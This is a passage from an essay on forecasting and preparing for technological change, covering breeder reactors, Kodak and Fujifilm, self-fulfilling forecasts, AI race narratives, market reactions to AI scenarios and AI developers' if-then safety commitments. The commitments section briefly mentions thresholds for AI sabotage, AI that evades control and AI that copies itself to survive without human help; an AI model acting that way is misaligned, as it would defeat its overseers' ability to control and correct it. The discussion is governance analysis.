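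Other countries went further. France began building Superphénix, a full-size breeder of 1,200 megawatts, in the mid-1970s and connected it to the grid in 1986. Over the next eleven years it produced less electricity than it could have made in one year at full power, and the government closed it. West Germany finished a smaller breeder at Kalkar but never switched it on, and cancelled the project in 1991. Japan's Monju reactor leaked sodium and caught fire in 1995, a few months after it first supplied power. It hardly ran again before the government abandoned it in 2016.

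Sodium was a large part of the problem. Breeders of this type use it as a coolant because it does not slow neutrons as water does, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water, which makes repairs slow and expensive. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, estimated in its 2010 history *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* that the industrial democracies had spent about $50 billion on breeders. The programmes rested on four assumptions, all of which the panel judged wrong: uranium would run short, breeders would soon compete on cost, they would be as safe and reliable as ordinary reactors, and governments could manage the risk that plutonium would go into weapons.

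The case for breeder reactors depended heavily on the price of uranium. Suppose a breeder costs $1 billion more to build than an ordinary reactor of the same size, and financing the difference costs 8 per cent a year, or $80 million. If the breeder saves 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year and the two reactors are otherwise equal, it breaks even when uranium costs $400 a kilogram. At the 1990 price of about $26 a kilogram, the uranium saved would have been worth about $5 million a year.

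Critics made this kind of argument at the time. The physicist Thomas Cochran challenged the commission's forecasts of demand and cost in a 1974 book. Three years later, a panel sponsored by the Ford Foundation concluded that uranium was plentiful enough for the country to wait. President Carter, who also feared the spread of plutonium, then tried to cancel Clinch River, but Congress kept funding it for six more years.

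The best defence of the breeder programmes is that they were insurance. Nobody in 1970 could be sure that uranium would stay cheap, and developing a reactor takes decades. This justifies research and perhaps a small prototype, which a government can stop when the evidence changes. It is a poor defence of Superphénix, which France built at full size before anyone had shown that a large breeder could run reliably. The insurance argument is stronger for countries with little uranium or coal of their own, such as France and Japan, than for the United States. Russia still runs two large breeders, and China and India have continued to build them, so the technology may yet find a use, though several decades later than predicted by the forecasts that justified the spending.

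The programmes also left behind dangerous plutonium, which several countries had separated from used fuel to start their breeders. India used some of its plutonium in a nuclear test in 1974. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, the largest such stock in the world, and in 2025 the government decided to turn it into a form suitable for burial.

### Did Kodak ignore digital photography?

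Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, invented the digital camera in 1975. His working model weighed about 3.6 kilograms and took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels on a cassette tape. In the popular story, managers hid the camera to protect film, and Kodak went bankrupt because it refused to see that digital photography was coming.

In 1981, after Sony announced an electronic camera, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, studied how soon such cameras could displace film. He later wrote in *The Decision Loom* (2011) that the study found digital photography could replace Kodak's main business, but that the company had about ten years to prepare. Barabba has an interest in remembering his forecast as a good one. If he reports it correctly, the study was right that digital photography would threaten film but expected the change too early, because film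 sales kept growing until about 2000. If Kodak had abandoned film in 1991, it would have given up nearly a decade of its best profits.

Kodak worked on digital photography during those years. Its researchers made a sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986. In 1991 it began selling a digital camera for press photographers that cost as much as a car, and in 1994 it built one of the first consumer models, which Apple sold. It also spent heavily trying to combine film and digital photography in products such as Photo CD, which put scanned film pictures on a disc. By 2005 Kodak sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

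But Kodak made little or no money from its digital cameras. A Harvard Business School case study reports that in 2001 it lost about $60 on each one it sold. Willy Shih, who ran the company's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, explained why in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016). Colour film has many precisely coated layers, and only a handful of companies could make it well enough to charge a high price, whereas any electronics company could buy the parts for a digital camera. Shih is defending decisions he helped to make, but the industry's later history supports him. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras peaked at about 121 million in 2010 and fell by more than 90 per cent over the next decade as people used their phones instead, so even complete success in cameras would have given Kodak only a few more good years.

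Kodak's more damaging choices concerned its other businesses. It bought Sterling Drug, a pharmaceutical company, for $5.1 billion in 1988 and sold it in pieces in 1994. That year it also spun off its chemicals division, largely to reduce debt. The division, which had grown out of Tennessee Eastman, a company that worked on the Manhattan Project, is still a large company. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

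Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese rival, had also expected digital imaging since the early 1980s, and in 2000 it still earned most of its profit from photography. It then cut its film business quickly, eliminating about 5,000 jobs in 2006, and spent the savings on businesses where its knowledge of chemistry was useful. It expanded production of a thin film that every liquid-crystal screen needed, bought a drug company, and sold skin cream based on its research into collagen and antioxidants. In 2001 it also raised its stake in Fuji Xerox, a profitable maker of office copiers, from 50 to 75 per cent.

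Shigetaka Komori, who led Fujifilm through these years, credits early and decisive action in his memoir, *Innovating Out of Crisis*. Luck also helped. Demand for flat screens boomed just as film sales collapsed, and Fujifilm had owned half of the copier business since 1962. It also had plenty of cash, while Kodak had spent years paying for Sterling. Diversification alone cannot explain the difference, because Kodak had tried it earlier and on a large scale. Fujifilm mostly moved into products close to what it already made and kept them.

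### What the three cases have in common

Bush, Franck and Barabba all made forecasts good enough to act on, but none could offer a course of action that the people in charge were both able and willing to take. More accurate dates would not have solved this problem. Truman would not give up the bomb without inspection, which Stalin would not accept. Kodak's managers could make good digital cameras, but not ones as profitable as film.

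The breeder programmes had the money, legal authority and political support that the atomic scientists lacked, but no one had both the power and the motive to question the forecast. The US Atomic Energy Commission predicted how much nuclear power the country would need and, until 1975, also promoted nuclear power. France could have stopped at much lower cost if it had made the construction of Superphénix conditional on the price of uranium and several years of good results from its smaller prototype.

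These cases are famous for ending badly, so they can't show how often good forecasts go to waste or how often heavy preparation pays off. Nor can anyone test whether events would have gone differently if Bohr's advice had been accepted in 1944, or if Kodak had had Fujifilm's cash and copier business. But a single case can disprove a general rule. Kodak's history shows that seeing a new technology coming twenty years ahead doesn't guarantee a company's survival, and the breeder reactors show that preparing too early can be expensive.

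## When does a forecast help bring about what it predicts?

The forecasts of uranium scarcity led to billions of dollars of spending on breeder reactors, but they could not make uranium scarce. A forecast of what people will do can help bring about what it predicts, because people can read it and act on it. If enough depositors hear that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their savings and it fails, even if it was sound before the withdrawals.

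The sociologist Robert Merton used this example in 1948, when he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". According to Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Merton meant "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Planners use "self-fulfilling" more loosely, for a forecast whose publication helps bring about what it predicts, whether or not it was false at first.

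Biggs calls a prophecy self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved do not realise that their belief caused the outcome. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it. The first condition is hard to check for bank runs, since insolvent banks fail too. Economic historians look at whether a bank's failure was predictable from its earlier accounts, and suspect a self-fulfilling run only if it was not.

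### The mathematics of a public forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon, both published in 1954, showed that this claim was too strong. If *p* is the published forecast and *f*(*p*) is the outcome that follows its publication, the forecast is accurate when *p* = *f*(*p*).

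Suppose a finance ministry forecasts what share of employers will stop hiring clerks next year. If it publishes nothing, 20 per cent will stop. Each ten percentage points in a published forecast persuade another 5 per cent of employers to stop, so a published forecast of *p* leads a share *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p* to stop. If the ministry published its private forecast of 20 per cent, 30 per cent of employers would stop, and its forecast would seem too low. The only published forecast that comes true is 40 per cent, the solution of *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Half of the employers who stop hiring in that case do so because of the forecast.

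Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one accurate public forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous and the outcome has upper and lower limits. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain why with a drawing of a square that has the forecast on its horizontal side and the outcome on its vertical side. The graph of *f* runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

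Promising to act when a forecast reaches a set level can make an accurate public forecast impossible. Suppose 60 per cent of employers would stop hiring, but the government has promised a wage subsidy as soon as the forecast reaches 30 per cent, and the subsidy would cut the figure to 10 per cent. If the forecast is below 30 per cent, there is no subsidy and 60 per cent of employers stop hiring. If it is 30 per cent or more, the government pays the subsidy and 10 per cent stop, so no public forecast can be right. The government could avoid this by tying the subsidy to the number of employers who have actually stopped hiring.

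The theorem also guarantees only that an accurate forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know *f*, including how many people will believe the announcement. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) considers this requirement so demanding that forecasters may never find the accurate forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found that when the economy itself is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

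### Why accuracy does not show that a forecast was harmless

Suppose a respected institute publishes a forecast *p* of the chance that two rival governments will start crash programmes to build AI weapons, and both governments read it. Let the chance after publication be *f*(*p*) = *p* − (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 0.9). The subtracted product is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, so each of those forecasts would be correct. The last column gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

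| Published chance | Chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 40% | 38.5% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 61.5% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.18 |

If an institute keeps correcting its forecast to match events, a forecast that starts at 60 per cent will drift up to 90, and one that starts at 40 will drift down to 10. Both will end up accurate and earn the same score, although the crash programmes are nine times as likely in the first case as in the second, so nobody could tell from the scores which institute had done harm.

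In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences its own target. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. The paper calls a model stable when the data that result from using it give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, and point out that a company can improve its predictions either by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it predicted.

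Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can always find well-calibrated public predictions efficiently, even when *f* has breaks, if it may choose its forecasts partly at random. He also showed that these predictions may still be very poor. For example, the 50 per cent forecast above is perfectly calibrated, yet it has the worst expected score of any forecast the institute could publish.

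These curves are hypothetical, and no one has measured one for AI. Past cases can at least show how forecasts have changed what firms and governments did.

### Moore's law as a shared timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. By the 1990s the American chip industry was using the trend as the baseline for its published technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep pace with the trend.

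The timetable was useful because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. A factory needed new printing machines, chemicals and design software at about the same time, and a supplier who finished two years early had nobody to sell to. With a common date, each firm could invest expecting the others to be ready. Some firms also tried to beat the date. The early roadmaps assumed a new generation every three years, but in the late 1990s leading manufacturers moved to a cycle of about two years.

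Physics limited how far the semiconductor industry's roadmap could bring about what it predicted. The 2001 edition projected processor clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010, but faster chips became too hot, and most processors in 2010 ran at 2 to 4 gigahertz. Chipmakers would also have had strong commercial reasons to shrink their components without a roadmap. The forecast probably affected the timing of progress more than its direction, though there is no way to test this.

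Sarma and colleagues suggest that shared expectations about AI could also coordinate useful work, such as safety research and preparing regulation. The chip industry's timetable helped because everyone following it wanted to meet its targets. A date for AGI gives a deadline to safety researchers, but also to companies that want to build it first.

### Internet traffic and the telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, executives at the telecoms company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in a 1998 report. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found from the available data that traffic had grown that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996 but was otherwise roughly doubling every year.

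Telecoms companies borrowed heavily and laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. While money was still coming in, rising share prices and equipment orders seemed to confirm the traffic forecast. When the boom ended, only a few per cent of the fibre was in use, and WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after a huge accounting fraud. The forecast had helped to get the cables laid, but it had not produced the traffic to fill them. In Biggs's account of investment bubbles, new investors' money similarly provides the returns promised to earlier ones, so the belief in high returns comes true until the bubble collapses.

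The claim about traffic was one of several causes. Congress had opened the industry to competition in 1996, capital was cheap, and investors were excited about the internet. Nobody can say how much less fibre the companies would have laid if the correct figure had been better known. Much of the surplus later proved useful because it made bandwidth cheap for video services, but the original lenders gained little from this.

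Lenders are exposed to expectations about AI in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reports that direct lending funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank, have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in the same report that a "sharp AI-led repricing" could set off a wider credit crunch. The lending does not prove that expectations are too high, because AI has often progressed faster than forecasters expected. But a company that borrows against revenue it expects in 2028 can fail if the technology does everything its founders promised, but not until 2031.

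### The German bomb and the missile gap

Germany made only a modest effort to build the atomic bomb that the founders of the Manhattan Project feared. In June 1942 physicists told its armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and the work continued on a small scale. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because his reason for being there had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. By the time the Americans knew that the forecast of a German bomb was wrong, the project had other purposes and a great deal of momentum.

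In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites photographed the launch sites, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now think there were about four.

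The forecast that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles proved wrong, partly because the United States built so many of its own, but the broader expectation of an arms race came true. Historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

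McNamara's account is too simple. The government settled on about 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the missile gap did not exist, and the air force had wanted many more. The false forecast made it politically easier to start a large programme, but it explains less about the programme's final size.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal" prophecy. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. Palacio-Vera uses the term "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. People who do the same as they expect others to do are "trackers", such as depositors who join a bank run.

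Planners usually hope their warnings will help prevent what they predict. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 recorded cases. Governments had sent money, doctors and soldiers, but it is unclear how much of this response was due to the forecast. President Obama announced the main American deployment a week before the estimate came out, though officials may have seen it earlier. Cases in Liberia also began to fall before most of the new treatment centres opened, as people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

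When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the forecaster will seem to have exaggerated, as engineers discovered after the year-2000 repairs. This gives forecasters who care about their reputations some reason to understate the danger.

### Does talk of an AI race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous in itself. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to skip precautions and stop talking to their rivals. Rivals who notice do the same, and the description becomes accurate.

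Documentary evidence suggests that expecting AI to be built anyway has led people to found companies that build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that, if AI was going to be built anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company similarly argues that powerful AI is coming regardless, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Both groups took the technology's arrival as given, and each added another well-funded company to the field. Altman has also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI by getting people interested in it. Altman has a motive to share the responsibility, however, because critics accuse his own company of accelerating AI development.

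A counterargument is that companies and governments have reasons to compete whatever anyone writes. AI is profitable, and armies and spies want it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried out a rival because it feared for its search business, a threat it could see without reading about superintelligence. Biggs raises a similar doubt about one of Merton's examples. Merton thought white Americans denied black Americans a good education because they believed them less intelligent, but Biggs suspects the belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear. A government that wants military supremacy may likewise use a rival's supposed progress as an excuse.

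Whether a forecast affects what two rivals do depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. Suppose that each of two governments values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between them at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Each does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An influential report that lowered this estimate from 70 to 60 per cent could start a race that neither side wanted. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each government does better to race whatever the other does, so changing its estimate would not change its choice.

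The higher value seems more accurate for companies already competing for customers. Governments are harder to judge, but talk probably influences them most when they could easily do nothing, as when they are deciding whether to start a crash programme. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. Critics objected that the commission had shown little evidence of any such programme in China. The missile gap is a reason to ask for that evidence before funding a response, though a government that waits for certainty may find that its rival really was racing.

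### Did *AI 2027* warn or accelerate?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes an American company and a Chinese one competing to automate AI research. It has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the American company slows down and a few people keep control. The project meant the scenario as a warning.

Some critics thought the scenario would have the opposite effect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scenarios like this serve as marketing for AI companies, which need investors to believe that AGI is near. Others worried that government readers would remember China's theft of the American model but forget that racing led to disaster.

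JD Vance, the US vice-president, was the scenario's best-known reader in government. He told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked about pausing, he worried that China might not pause as well, and that Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. The scenario cannot have given him his view on pausing, although his answer looks like the reaction that the critics feared. In February, two months before the scenario came out, he had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. Reading the scenario evidently did not change his mind.

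The timing also counts against a large effect on investment. By February 2025, before *AI 2027* was published, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced plans to spend more than $300 billion in a year, mostly on data centres. *AI 2027* may have helped a later funding round or persuaded some readers to work on safety, but nobody has measured either effect, so claims that it accelerated AI or made the world safer are conjecture.

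### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

The market reaction to a scenario published in February 2026 is better documented. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI replaces white-collar workers so quickly that American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38 per cent (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2026). Citrini introduces it as "a scenario, not a prediction" (reproduced in OODA Loop, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*).

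On Monday the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 per cent and that IBM fell 13 per cent, and links these falls to the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

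The largest of those falls has another explanation. According to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026), IBM's shares dropped after Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could modernize COBOL, an old programming language used on many IBM machines. On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8 per cent, and IBM recovered part of its loss.

Investors had also been selling for weeks before the essay. The S&P 500 fell 1.57 per cent on 12 February because of fears about AI, and its software companies were by then down 27 per cent since October (Edwards, *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold*, 2026). On 24 February, the day after the Dow's fall, software shares were down more than 30 per cent from their October peak (Westbrook, *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral*, 2026), so most of their decline came before the essay. Earlier falls had followed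 minor product releases, including a logistics tool from a tiny company that used to sell karaoke equipment (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said the essay gave investors who were already worried something to focus on. He also told Bloomberg that he would not have made it free if he had expected shares to move (PYMNTS, *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*).

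We know how far prices fell, but can only guess how much of the fall the essay caused. A proper test would compare the share prices of companies named in the essay with those of similar companies it left out, minute by minute, and would exclude companies with other news. Even if the essay had a large effect on Monday's prices, its scenario would have been self-fulfilling only if lower share prices had then caused the layoffs it described, perhaps by pushing software companies to cut costs. *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a Kent Clark Center survey in which only 10 per cent of economists agreed that an AI productivity boom would reduce the valuations of firms with many white-collar employees, while 29 per cent disagreed and 61 per cent were uncertain.

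In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says sent thousands of Americans into a panic. Media historians now think that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so stories about the power of a forecast can themselves be exaggerated. In a ratings survey that night, only about 2 per cent of the people questioned were listening to the play.

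*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) measures one step in this process more carefully, using data from a website where people bet on future events. After the odds moved by at least five points, news articles cited them about a third more often over the next three days than in matched periods for the same question. The estimate covers only 2,313 of the 44,976 moves, because the rest fell in periods with no relevant articles. Citations apparently did not increase after sharp moves in technology markets, perhaps because reporters cover product launches directly. The result shows that odds can become news, but not that the news then changes events.

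### How to publish without feeding the boom

A forecaster can start by stating the policy that each forecast assumes. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, since an official cannot tell from a bare 20 per cent chance whether acting would change it. Stating the policy also reminds readers that the outcome is partly up to them. The Ebola estimate was conditional, but the figure of 1.4 million spread more widely than the words "if nothing changed". Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody learns what would have happened under the policy the government rejected.

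In experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC's news website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range made readers see more uncertainty but reduced their trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Central banks also use fan charts and scenarios, among other tools, and BIS (2026) advises choosing between them according to the uncertainty that a bank needs to explain. But nobody has shown that publishing a range stops investors or rivals from acting on the most exciting number in it.

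Scoring forecasts works best against exaggerated claims about the present. Coffman and Odlyzko used traffic data alone to show that Internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days, and investors who had checked that claim could have saved a great deal of money. Scores are of little use for a one-time event such as the arrival of AGI, and they don't show whether a forecast was accurate because it helped cause the outcome it predicted.

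Disclosing interests is less effective than it sounds. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimate was high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, raising their average suggestion from about $20 to $24. The people they advised discounted the advice too little and made worse estimates. Disclosure still helps experts who have time to check a claim. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when the company announced its o3 model's score. Knowing earlier would have allowed them to make a more informed choice.

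Separating forecasting from fundraising is safer. During the telecoms boom, analysts at investment banks recommended shares in companies whose business their employers wanted. In 2003 ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting charges, and new rules separated research from investment banking. Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira and colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009) that analysts with such conflicts were afterwards no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but that recommendations overall became less informative. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. These institutions would face the same trade-off, because the people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that is raising money to build the next one. Forecasters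 who are not on a company's payroll are also not fully independent if they belong to the same social circles as its developers.

Officials keep some plans secret because disclosure could do too much harm. In 2012 about two dozen European and IMF officials prepared for Greece to leave the euro. They never put the whole plan into one document, because a leak could have started a run on Greek banks and caused the exit they were preparing for. The secrecy worked, but it kept parliaments from questioning the plan and kept the officials who would have carried it out from rehearsing it. Secrecy can also reveal a plan. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that physicists there were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

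Refusing to plan at all is worse. Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the British government told departments not to prepare for a vote to leave, apart from some work on financial stability. A parliamentary committee later called this "gross negligence". If a plan could start a panic or alarm a rival, a government can publish who is responsible, what money and powers they have and when they will review it, and show the sensitive details privately to a parliamentary committee or an auditor. Voters then have to trust those few people to object to a bad plan, and will not know whether anyone did until the government publishes the details or has to use them.

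## Do AI developers keep their advance commitments when the conditions are met?

AI developers have published more of their plans than most organizations preparing for a discontinuity. In 2023 Anthropic promised to take certain precautions if its models became dangerous enough, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI came close to meeting the conditions for some of their most demanding promises. Both took protective steps but also rewrote the promises as they neared those conditions.

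### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take stated protective steps if its AI reaches a stated capability. The developer needs a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, a required protection and someone with the power to decide. It does not have to forecast when a model will reach the threshold.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The protections for this threshold include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger defences against theft of the model. Anthropic's own experts assess the risk, then its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

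OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic parts. The OpenAI column below describes the April 2025 version, which the company began rewriting in August 2026 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Google DeepMind column describes its 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
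|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
| What follows | A published assessment of the risk, with planned protections for each threshold | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release |
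| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Internal review bodies |
| If a rival goes ahead | No promise to meet the strictest standards alone | May lower its requirements | May not follow the framework if others do not adopt similar ones |

In all three companies, executives judge their own product. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds also differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

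OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its rules. It promised that it would first confirm that a rival had changed the risks, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

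### Why a sincere promise may not be worth keeping

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But people know that if they put up houses anyway, the government will do better to protect the houses. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce but not the best one to carry out when the time comes.

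A developer can gain by promising to pause and later lose by keeping the promise. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance that its AI will reach a dangerous threshold. Promising to pause at that threshold would immediately win the trust of customers, staff and regulators, which is worth $3 billion. The pause would cost $10 billion in lost sales and save the company $4 billion in expected damage from accidents, a net cost of $6 billion. Making the promise and keeping it therefore has an expected gain of $1.8 billion (3 − 0.2 × 6). But if the AI does reach the threshold, the developer already has its $3 billion and would lose $6 billion by pausing. Outsiders who can do the same calculation will not trust the promise.

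The promise also becomes less attractive as the threshold gets closer. Once the chance of reaching it passes 50 per cent, the expected cost exceeds $3 billion, and a developer that intended to keep its word would no longer make the promise.

Several arrangements could change the decision at the threshold:

| Situation when the AI reaches the threshold | Developer's net gain from pausing |
|---|---|
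| It would pause alone, and breaking the promise costs nothing | −$6 billion |
| Breaking the promise brings a $1 million fine | −$5.999 billion |
| An outside assessor would expose the breach, costing $3 billion in lost trust | −$3 billion |
| Rivals pause too, so lost sales fall to $2 billion | +$2 billion |

The fine in the second row is the maximum for a single violation of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A contract could set a much larger penalty, if another party were willing to sign it. Apart from the fine, these amounts are invented, and they count only damage to the company itself. An accident could do far more harm to everyone else, so a pause that loses the company money may still be the right choice for society.

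### How Anthropic's promises changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The company has revised the policy eight times since then.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It also doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below.

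Anthropic kept its promise to apply its next security standard when a model needed it, but first it made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Eight days later it applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It acted before establishing that the model needed the extra protection, because it could no longer rule this out.

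The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated the protections it planned to put in place regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

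GovAI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even if a company is right to break a promise, it should answer for having made one it was bound to break.

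Earlier versions of the policy were also conditional, because they allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. But many readers, including some who had discussed the policy with Anthropic employees, had understood it as a promise to pause even if rivals did not.

### Can a firm promise do harm?

Developers argue that a rigid promise made with too little knowledge can be worse than no promise, and Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Under its three-month assessment schedule, staff were pushed to repeat assessments when they could have been improving them. An early threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive without human help would have required stronger safeguards than the company later thought necessary. Tests fixed in advance can also miss new dangers.

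This is a good reason to revise thresholds and tests. Not all of Anthropic's revisions weakened its policy. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to demand outside reviews.

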